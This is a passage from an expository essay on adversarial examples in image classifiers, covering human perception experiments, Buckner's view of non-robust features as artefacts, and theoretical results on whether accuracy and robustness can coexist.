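To test whether the perturbations had only hidden useful parts of the pictures, Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures for which neither answer was correct, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the only options were "cat" and "dog". In all three sets, viewers chose the target class more than half the time. Poorer image quality would not explain why they favoured that wrong answer over the other.

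Brief viewing leaves little time for feedback between areas of the brain. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that such feedback may protect people who can look for longer. They also allow that people with unlimited time may be vulnerable to other adversarial examples, which attacks on networks don't find.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side. For example, both might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the version that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. Averaged over the four budgets, they chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about roughly 56% of the time.

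With a perturbation budget of 2 levels, people's choices followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, which is unlikely to be chance given how many people took part. A network that was not used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3% of trials. If a chooser follows the perturbation on a share p of trials and guesses between two options on the rest, the expected agreement is p + (1 − p)/2. This gives a p of about 4% for the people and 71% for the network.

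These experiments are better evidence that the perturbations influence people than that people don't notice the influence. Participants made few mistakes classifying single pictures, even with perturbations of 16 levels, so they did not mistake the omelette for a cat. But in a control experiment, people found pictures with the original perturbation more distorted than pictures with a mirrored copy of it. They could evidently see part of the change, though Veerabadran and colleagues found that perceived distortion did not explain participants' choices.

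### Pictures that fool robust networks and people

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those made with standard networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used both kinds of ResNet-50 to perturb pictures from nine animal classes. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and named the class.

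The largest ℓ2 budget in the researchers' main experiments was 30, ten times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used on a similar set of photographs. Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, that budget would change each value by about 20 levels out of 255. Perturbations made with one of the robust networks led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference to how often people chose a class other than the original.

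People can see the changes in these pictures, so the pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They show that some perturbations can change what people recognise. The standard network's perturbations had almost no effect on people under the same size limit, so size alone does not explain why people disregard them. People could probably see the noise but found nothing in it that they use to recognise animals.

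Robust networks still don't classify as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust networks confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks tested matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

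The experiment's design partly explains the networks' low scores. Two networks that disagree can't both match a person who has to choose one of their two labels, so the average for the four networks had to be about 50%. The experiment could still show whether one network was closer to people than the others, but none clearly was. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

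Brain recordings also indicate that training a network to ignore small changes doesn't ensure that it will use the features that people or monkeys use. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares how networks and the visual cortex of macaque monkeys distinguish between classes, picture by picture. Adversarially trained networks had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another but only 0.27 with the monkeys, slightly lower than other networks' correlation with the monkeys.

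### Fine detail and texture

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Ilyas contrasted a dog's floppy ear, which stays recognisable after a small change to the pixels, with a very faint pattern that predicts the class. He suggested that non-robust features may be textures or fine details. Engineers describe such details as high spatial frequencies, meaning that brightness rises and falls many times across a short stretch of the picture. The same article reports that Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University filtered out the high frequencies and found that networks became less accurate, as one would expect if the networks had been using those frequencies.

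Fine detail can't fully explain why humans miss these features. The article also describes a defence that rebuilt each picture without the high-frequency noise found in most adversarial examples. It worked until another team defeated it with changes on a larger scale.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes networks trained to classify while imitating activity in the human visual cortex. The networks became more robust, especially when they imitated later stages of visual processing. The study treats this gain as separate from the spatial frequencies the networks rely on.

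Texture and shape also seem to matter. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often altered textures and weakened or strengthened the edges of objects, though they did not test which of these changes influenced people. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of a picture, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant areas directly. Both classified about 86% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but the self-attention network relied more on shape (46.9% against 41.7% on a standard measure).

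When people compared pictures perturbed using the two networks, they more often chose the self-attention network's version as the better match for the target class. Its perturbations contained stronger edges, and people's preferences rose slightly with edge strength. Perturbations therefore seem to influence people partly by altering outlines.

Veerabadran and colleagues note that larger networks trained on more data have become more robust to ordinary image damage, and that some now handle certain kinds of noise better than people do. Their errors still differ from human errors. The two networks in this comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't tell from their shape scores how much today's largest vision models depend on texture.

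### Signal, noise and artefacts

A pattern that helps a network but that people ignore might be a real property of the objects or something the network's processing creates. In the debate about non-robust features, critics tended to call them noise, while defenders called them real patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that they may instead be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world.

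A lens flare is an artefact that shows where a lamp is and how bright it is, but there are no coloured discs in the room, and a different lens would have produced a different flare. An artefact can also mislead anyone who doesn't know where it comes from. When a train passes, the Doppler effect makes the pitch of its horn seem to drop. A naive listener may conclude that the horn changed its note, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

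Buckner finds an example closer to machine learning in the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Suppose the signal is −1 for half of each cycle and then jumps to +1 for the other half. With n waves, the approximation is

$$S_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin((2k-1)x)}{2k-1}$$

Just after the jump, this sum rises too high. With 5 waves it peaks at 1.18, a twentieth of a cycle after the jump. With 125 waves it still peaks at 1.18, but only a five-hundredth of a cycle after the jump. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump without removing it. The peak therefore locates the jump very accurately, but someone who takes its height for the signal's height will overestimate the signal by 18%.

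Buckner thinks the many transformations inside a neural network could produce predictive artefacts in a similar way. Interference between features in superposition might be one source. Such an artefact would differ from an adversarial bug because it would carry information about the label in ordinary pictures.

Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on its use. In a shorter article, Buckner considers a heart monitor that uses a Fourier series. The overshoot could help a doctor time the heartbeat, but an engineer who used its height to set the voltage of a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

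### Green and grue

Buckner connects the debate to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date t and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements predict different colours after t. Everyone expects emeralds to stay green, and Goodman asked what justifies this.

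The date in its definition doesn't show that "grue" is artificial, because whether a colour word needs a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue before t and green afterwards. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards", and would think that ours was the word with a date in it. Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of description and reasoning, which might be a historical accident.

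Nakkiran's modified brightness feature resembles grue, because it agrees with ordinary brightness on every picture in the distribution and reverses outside it. More unmodified pictures from the same distribution would never provide a reason to prefer one feature over the other, so something else, such as the training method, must determine the choice.

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that natural selection largely shaped which things look alike to us, and that our ancestors survived partly because those similarities were a reliable guide to the world. This gives us some reason to trust the categories that strike us as natural. It does not fully solve Goodman's puzzle, because all of that evolution took place before t, when grue would have worked just as well as green.

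Buckner points out that Quine's argument gives us a reason to trust the similarities we notice but no reason to distrust the ones we miss. Our ancestors evolved to cope with their own surroundings, where they had no need to predict how proteins fold. Quine himself expected that mature sciences would "slough off the muddy old notion of kind" and keep whichever features gave the best-confirmed theories. By that standard, a feature people can't perceive can still be a sound basis for prediction.

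Many birds have four types of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, while most people have three. A patch of feathers that looks dull to us may be vivid to another bird and important in choosing a mate. A biologist who left out the extra colours because people can't see them would miss a real property of the feathers.

If people can never grasp such features, Buckner says, explanations that use them may not give us the feeling of understanding that many philosophers expect from science. But he adds that an explanation can have other merits, including accuracy, precision and holding under varied conditions. Non-robust features may fall short on the last of these.

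Buckner sometimes treats "non-robust" as if it meant "incomprehensible to humans", but people can understand some non-robust features. A cat's whiskers, for example, are easy to see, but a small change to the pixels can disrupt them. Quine's argument supports using features that people can't perceive, which is a separate matter from whether a feature is fragile.

### How could one tell that a feature is an artefact?

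The relabelled-data experiments show that perturbations carry information about the classes, but this does not rule out artefacts, which can also carry information. For example, a network could learn from lens flares where the lamps are.

Buckner recommends sorting non-robust features into kinds and finding out how each arises. He would discard Goh's mixtures of a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, because the robust part alone predicts at least as well. Sums of many faint patterns may be worth keeping. (Buckner describes these sums as robust, but Goh offered them as examples of useful features that are not.)

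Knowing what causes an artefact can also make it possible to remove it. Early image generators often produced faint checkerboard patterns, which researchers traced to the spacing of one operation in the network and its interaction with the data. They could then predict when the patterns would appear and change the operation to reduce them. If a non-robust feature likewise appeared or disappeared when a detail of the network's design changed but the data did not, that would be evidence that the feature is an artefact.

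Buckner also proposes triangulation, which means applying many methods to the same data and checking whether they find the same pattern. The results so far are mixed. Different network designs learn many of the same fragile patterns from labelled pictures, but Li and colleagues found that methods that learn without labels pick up much less from these patterns. Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods share a flaw, just as photographs taken with many different lenses may all show flares that were not in the room.

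Human vision is a more independent check, since it developed very differently. Veerabadran and colleagues generated perturbations with two network designs, and both sets shifted people's choices in the predicted direction. They infer that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle regularities in natural pictures. If so, the perturbations are probably not entirely an artefact of how networks process images. But the effect on people was small, so most of what influences the networks could still be such an artefact.

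Another way to test whether a feature is an artefact is to see whether intervening on it changes what it predicts. While working in Germany, Buckner had migraines with visual disturbances only when he cycled through a certain forest on sunny days. The disturbances predicted the forest perfectly, but treating them with medicine would not have changed the forest. If someone could use a feature of a protein to change how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the feature is not an artefact. Buckner adds that this test may be too strict as a general requirement, because some sciences manage with patterns that hold across many situations even if nobody can intervene on them.

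To find out where a pattern in a photograph comes from, a researcher has to change the scene or the camera, because editing a picture of a frog doesn't change the frog. Suppose a network recognises frogs partly by a faint pattern in their pictures, and a researcher photographs the same frog with several cameras. If the pattern disappears with a different camera, it comes from the equipment, and every network trained on the same collection might have learned it. If it appears with every camera but changes when the frog's skin dries out, it comes from the frog. A pattern from the camera could still help sort new photographs taken with the same equipment, but it would mislead a biologist who wanted to know what distinguishes frogs from toads.

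## Could training on the same data have produced an equally accurate and robust classifier?

If fragile patterns carry information about the label that nothing else in the picture carries, a classifier that ignores them has to be less accurate, so the most accurate classifier will be vulnerable. But if another classifier could be just as accurate and also robust, gradient descent produced a worse design than it could have. Mathematicians have constructed tasks of both kinds, so the dispute is about which kind classifying real photographs resembles.

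### A task in which accuracy rules out robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task that Tramèr and Boneh later adapted. Each input has one reliable coordinate that matches the label y 95% of the time and 10,000 weak coordinates, each with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. The average of the weak coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses its sign is correct on 99.87% of inputs. If an attacker shifts every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label, that classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the reliable coordinate is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

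Other classifiers might combine the two kinds of coordinate more cleverly, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for all of them. If a classifier errs on a share δ of ordinary inputs, and the reliable coordinate is correct with probability p, then against this attack

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate can't have robust accuracy above 19%, and one that is 96% accurate can't exceed 76%. For the classifier that averages the weak coordinates, δ is 0.13%, so the limit is about 2.5%. Its actual robust accuracy, 0.13%, is well below that. The most accurate classifier possible uses all the coordinates and reaches about 99.95%, which limits its robust accuracy to about 1%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable coordinate reaches it.

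The proof uses inputs that no classifier can tell apart. Suppose the label is +1 and the attacker lowers every weak coordinate by 0.06. The weak coordinates now look as they would if the label were −1, while the reliable coordinate is still +1 in 95% of cases. The same combination occurs in ordinary data when the label is −1 and the reliable coordinate is wrong, as it is for 5% of inputs with that label. A classifier that answers +1 is right about the attacked input but wrong about the ordinary one. The combination is 19 times as common under attack, so each percentage point of robust accuracy lowers standard accuracy by at least a nineteenth of a point. More training data would not help, because the two kinds of input are identical.

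The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on how far the attacker can shift each coordinate. With shifts of 0.01, the average of the weak coordinates is still correct for 97.7% of inputs, so it beats the reliable coordinate on both accuracy and robustness. With shifts of 0.02, it is correct for 84%. The proof requires the attacker to be able to shift coordinates by at least 0.06, twice the mean of a weak coordinate, because smaller shifts can't make one class look exactly like the other.

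Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Standard training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training also produced a robust classifier when it could use only the well-correlated pixels. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

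Later theory has found similar conflicts elsewhere. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a certain family of normally distributed classes, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of standard accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case. But such proofs cover only chosen distributions, so *From Approximation to Emergence* states only that the trade-off occurs for some distributions.

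### Is the classifier too simple?

Restricting the classifier can also make accuracy and robustness conflict. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, discuss a task for which Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran attributed this to the simplicity of linear classifiers, since a more complex classifier might be both. That explanation doesn't apply to the task with 10,000 weak coordinates, where the limit holds for classifiers of any complexity.

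Morris and colleagues let the classifier draw a boundary of any shape and compared the most accurate boundary with the one that makes the fewest errors under attack. If the data are spread smoothly enough and the most accurate boundary has no sharp corners, the distance between the two is at most proportional to the attack budget ε. With corners, the distance is at most proportional to √ε. So for a small enough budget, robust training barely moves the boundary.

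This result is compatible with the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues found, partly because the theorem assumes smoothly spread data, while their reliable coordinate takes only two values. The constant in front of ε can also grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, so with 10,000 coordinates the guarantee may be too loose to be useful at a budget of 0.06. Finally, a boundary that moves only slightly can still cross many inputs if they lie close to it.

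### Are the classes in real datasets far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image datasets don't require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If pictures of different classes are always more than twice the attacker's budget apart, the attacker can't perturb two pictures from different classes into the same picture. They therefore searched four datasets for the closest pairs of pictures with different labels. Distances are in ℓ∞, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

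| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training picture | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of images with different labels differs by 54 of the 255 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, while the usual attacker may change each value by only 8. The measurements for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels.

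Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists if any two classes are separated by at least 2r. This classifier assigns each input to the closest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to the nearest input that could ever occur in it. An ordinary picture of a dog is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, the picture is still less than r from the dog class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

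The proof is sound, but it concerns every picture that could occur, while the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that nearly identical pictures from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. They add that the conclusion follows if the datasets represent the full distribution well.

We can test this reply on the task with 10,000 weak coordinates, for which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from that task, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 4.4 apart in ℓ∞, more than 70 times the budget of 0.06, so the sample would easily pass the separation test. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest difference in any coordinate, and with 10,000 noisy coordinates some difference is nearly always large. Two photographs likewise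 almost always differ a lot in some pixel, even if they show the same kind of animal. The measurements rule out the simplest conflict, near-identical pictures with different labels in the same dataset, but they are weak evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists for new pictures.

Yang and colleagues also object that Tsipras and colleagues' task is unrealistic, because its classes overlap and it allows perturbations that are large relative to the gap between the class means. This is a fair reason not to treat the task as a model of photographs. But nobody can check directly whether classes of photographs overlap in a similar way, because the distribution of photographs can't be written down.

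People also show that considerable accuracy and robustness can go together, since small perturbations hardly affect how they classify pictures. But they may not be as accurate as a standard network. Tsipras and colleagues point out that machines outperform people on some benchmarks, and suggest that fragile patterns may be part of the reason. If so, a robust classifier could match human accuracy and still be less accurate than a standard network.

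Researchers still disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls the trade-off an inherent flaw of adversarial training, but also cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether the trade-off is unavoidable. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the trade-off comes from current training methods and not from the images, as Yang and colleagues concluded.

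### A perfect classifier that standard training misses

Even when a robust classifier with perfect accuracy exists, standard training may find a different one. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which many boundaries classify every ordinary input correctly. Standard training uses the second coordinate because that coordinate predicts the label, even though it is fragile, while robust training ignores it and finds a boundary that is perfectly accurate and robust.

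A noise-free version of the earlier task shows how this can happen. Let the reliable coordinate always equal y, and let each of the 10,000 weak coordinates equal 0.03y. A classifier that uses only the reliable coordinate labels every input correctly, even after any ℓ∞ change below 1.

When gradient descent trains a linear classifier from weights of zero, each weight grows in proportion to the size of its coordinate, so each weak coordinate gets 0.03 times the weight of the reliable one. With the reliable coordinate's weight scaled to 1, the total score for an input labeled +1 is 1 + 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 10. An attacker who lowers every coordinate by s reduces the score by s × (1 + 10,000 × 0.03) = 301s, so a shift of 0.034 reverses the answer. The trained classifier is as accurate as one that uses the reliable coordinate alone, but a shift about 30 times smaller is enough to fool it.

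The loss never penalises the weak coordinates, because they are always right and using them makes the classifier more confident. Under the ℓ2 distance, however, the trained classifier is harder to fool than one that uses only the reliable coordinate, since an attacker needs a change of length 3.2 rather than 1. Standard training in this example finds the most robust linear boundary for ℓ2 but a poor one for another distance, whereas Ilyas and colleagues write that any standard loss would miss the robust boundary in their example.

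Even if such a classifier exists, there may be no practical way to find it from the data. Constructing Yang and colleagues' perfect classifier requires knowing every picture that could occur. Morris and colleagues extended Yang and colleagues' theorem to finite samples, but their proof assumes on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where ε is the perturbation budget, d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, a budget of 0.03 and C = 2 give a number with more than 9,000 digits. Fewer examples may well be enough, since the proof only shows that this many suffice under its assumptions. Computation may also be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite a constructed task in which finding a robust classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one.

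### How much data does robustness need?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that even in a simple task, learning a robust classifier can require many more examples than learning an accurate one. This gap holds for every training algorithm and model type.

A simple example shows why robustness can require more training data. Suppose each of 10,000 coordinates has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1, where y is the label (+1 or -1), and the attacker may shift each coordinate by 0.05. A classifier that weights them equally is almost perfect, even under attack. But a learner doesn't know the means, so it multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results and uses these averages as weights.

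With 10 training examples, the typical error in each weight is 0.32, about three times the true mean of 0.1. These errors are random and mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, so standard accuracy is already 99.9%. But an attacker can push each coordinate in the direction that does harm given its weight, even when that weight is mostly error, so robust accuracy is only about 16%. With 100 examples, the errors shrink to 0.1 and robust accuracy rises to 99.8%. Testing only on ordinary inputs would barely have shown the benefit of the extra 90 examples.

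Much of the vulnerability after 10 examples comes from noise in the weights, not from anything predictive in the data, which makes it resemble an adversarial bug. Vulnerability caused by too little data therefore does not by itself support the claim of Ilyas and colleagues.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) reports that, for a mixture of normal distributions under ℓ∞ attacks, the gap Schmidt and colleagues found is a factor of at least the order of √d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so √d is about 55. If the factor for photographs were exactly √d, the training set would have to grow from 50,000 pictures to almost 3 million. This is only a rough indication of scale, because photographs are not normally distributed.

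Even when the classes are well separated, learning a robust classifier can require more data than learning an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) assumes that a robust linear classifier exists and proves lower bounds on the number of examples needed to learn one. In the same setting, the number needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

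Real networks show a gap that fits this account. Yang and colleagues tested a network that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. It withstood PGD on about 93% of the training pictures but only 43.5% of the test pictures. The network could therefore represent a boundary that was robust around most of the training pictures, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones. We can't tell from this result alone whether more data or a better training method would fix that.

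### How large must the network be?

Another possible obstacle is the network's size. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a result about how smooth a model of a given size can be. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. A low constant guarantees robustness if the outputs for different classes are far enough apart.

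Suppose a model has p adjustable parameters and fits n training examples with d dimensions each. If the labels contain noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then up to constants and logarithmic factors

$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A network with that many parameters could be smooth. With a hundredth as many, about 1.5 million, the minimum steepness would be ten times higher. Only the ratio is meaningful, because the proved constant is tiny. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version of the bound with a factor of 1/512.

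The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of the input distribution that keeps smooth functions close to their average. If a function f has Lipschitz constant L, then

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f]|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. In high dimensions, a smooth function therefore rarely strays far from its average, which makes it hard for the function to follow random noise in the labels. For one fixed function, the chance of matching the noise noticeably on n examples shrinks roughly like exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters offers roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions to choose from, if we ignore logarithmic factors. One of them can be expected to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

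*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves a version without the isoperimetry assumption, and *Four Extensions* covers other settings, such as data in which successive examples depend on one another. It is still uncertain how the law applies to photographs. Pixels in a photograph are strongly related, so the effective number of dimensions is probably far below 3,072. The law also concerns networks that fit noise, as in Nakkiran's black-and-white task, where a network became steep because it had memorised wrong labels. A network that doesn't fit noise may need fewer parameters.

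Size is also only a necessary condition under this law. A large network *can* be smooth, but training may still produce a steep one.

### Which solution does gradient descent reach?

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions and not others. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data.

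They studied networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the input's values, adds a constant called its bias term, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds the outputs of some units, subtracts those of the others, and classifies the input by the sign of the total.

Their simplest example has as many training inputs as dimensions, say 10,000. Input i has the value √10,000 = 100 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else, so the inputs are all at right angles to one another. Half are labeled +1 and half −1. Two different networks, each with one hidden unit per training input, output the correct +1 or −1 for every input.

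In the robust network, unit i multiplies coordinate i by 0.02 and subtracts 1. For its own input, it gets 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1. For every other input, it gets 0 − 1 = −1, so it outputs zero. A small change to an input can't switch on the other units, because each is 1 below its threshold. Fooling the network takes a change of at least 50 in ℓ2 length.

In the fragile network, unit i multiplies coordinate i by 0.01 and has no bias term. It also gives 1 for its own input, but for every other input it is exactly at its threshold of zero. If we take an input labeled +1 and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to inputs labeled −1, each of their units outputs 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. Together they contribute −2, so the network's output falls from +1 to −1. This change has length 0.04 × √5,000, or about 2.8, while any two training inputs are 141 apart.

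Earlier results explain why training favours the second kind of network. Take gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and one of two common losses, the logistic or the exponential. Once such training has fitted all the examples well enough, the parameters keep growing, but their direction settles towards a solution of

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } i$$

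Here θ is the list of all parameters and N_θ(x) is the network's output. The method minimises the size of the parameters while requiring every example's output to have the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. It may stop at a point that meets the standard conditions for a minimum but isn't the best one. The fragile network has smaller parameters than the robust one, since its weights are half as large and it has no bias terms. The robust network's bias terms keep the other units safely switched off, but they don't improve the output on any unmodified example, so minimising the parameters discourages them.

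This is surprising because a linear classifier with small weights and outputs of at least 1 has a wide gap between its boundary and the data, which makes it robust to ℓ2 changes. But a network with a hidden layer can have small parameters without having a wide gap.

Vardi and colleagues proved that under the following assumptions, *every* network that meets the conditions for a minimum is fragile:

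- The network has one hidden layer, of any width.
- All training inputs have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another.
- The number of examples is small, at most about a third of the number of dimensions even if the right angles are exact.
- Both labels are reasonably common.

The same perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, then reverses the network's answer on every training example. With m examples in d dimensions, its length is at most of order √(d/m), yet a robust network that withstands changes of order √d also exists. For 3,072 dimensions, the result would cover at most about 1,000 examples, far fewer than CIFAR-10 has. In simulations, however, the effect persisted with many more examples than dimensions. At least 92% of the examples had outputs at or near the minimum allowed, and one small perturbation reversed the answers on all of these. Changing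 the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

The labels in these simulations were random, so the networks had no predictive pattern to learn and memorised their examples. Implicit bias can therefore make a network fragile even when the data contain no useful features.

### When the fragile direction is also predictive

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) applied the argument to new inputs and to data grouped in k clusters, where all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. There can't be too many clusters, each label must cover a fair share of them, and the training set must be large enough to include an example from every cluster.

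Under these assumptions, standard training of a network with one hidden layer gives high accuracy on new inputs, however many units the network has. An equally accurate and robust network also exists, with one unit per cluster and bias terms that keep the other clusters' units off. Changing its answer requires a perturbation longer than √d/8. But training produces a network that responds to all the cluster directions at once, and a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) reverses its answer on almost every new input. If the constant factor were 1, a perturbation of length √d/10 would be enough with 100 clusters, and √d/100 with 10,000.

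The perturbation moves an input along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. Frei and colleagues also proved that an input's position along this direction predicts the label almost perfectly. So the attacker is altering a predictive feature that a small change can reverse, as Ilyas and colleagues describe. The same direction works against every network that training could reach, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks. Yet the data did not require a network to rely on this feature, because the robust network gets the same accuracy by recognising each cluster separately.

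In this task too, the same training examples can produce an accurate and robust classifier. When the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, is both accurate and robust. The trained network fails because of which solution gradient descent finds among those that fit the data. A larger network may not help for the same reason, since Bubeck and Sellke's law allows a smooth solution but training finds a different one.

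In *Feature Averaging* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues proved that gradient descent biases each hidden unit towards an average of several cluster centres, even though the network could have represented each centre separately. An attacker can then shift an input in the direction opposite to that average. They report signs of this averaging in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is some evidence that the effect is not confined to perpendicular clusters. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) also analyses how a network learns features on structured data, under both standard and adversarial training.

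Photographs are much messier than these clusters. Pictures of cats and dogs share fur, eyes and backgrounds, so their directions overlap. Modern networks also have dozens of layers. The theorems prove that gradient descent *can* fail to find a robust classifier that is equally accurate, but they don't establish how much of an ordinary image classifier's vulnerability arises this way. Li, Pan and colleagues expect more detailed supervision, such as labels for the separate groups within a class, to make networks more robust. Testing this on the same pictures would help to find out. If finer labels alone make a network more robust without making it less accurate, those pictures could already have produced a better classifier.

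## What happens when training is changed to discourage non-robust features?

Networks trained in the standard way use fragile patterns because the data contain them and the training objective doesn't penalise using them. An engineer who wants a robust network can therefore edit the data or change the objective, and researchers have tried both.

### Removing fragile patterns from the data

Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a training set in which the label is predictable only from the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Let F_C be the set of those features, D the original distribution and D_R the new one. Every feature f in F_C should stay as predictive as before:

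$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]$$

For every other feature, the average on the left should be 0, so that the feature no longer predicts anything. Since it isn't possible to edit the features of a photograph directly, the team worked through the robust network's second-to-last layer. Let g(x) be that layer's outputs for a picture x. For each training picture x with label y, the procedure is:

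1. Pick another training picture at random, whatever its class.
2. Change its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's outputs for it are as close as possible to g(x). On CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps.
3. Add the result to the new training set with the label y.

Suppose x shows a frog and the random picture shows a truck. The edited picture then has the frog features that the robust network responds to, plus whatever fragile patterns the truck picture contained. Those leftovers don't predict the label "frog", because the starting pictures are random. (This assumes that step 2 doesn't alter features outside F_C.)

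Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this "robustified" set in the standard way and tested it on ordinary pictures.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, pictures edited with a standard network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
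| Adversarial, ordinary pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The third row is a control. Editing pictures in the same way, but with a standard network's features, produced almost no robustness. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability comes partly from the dataset, not only from the training method.

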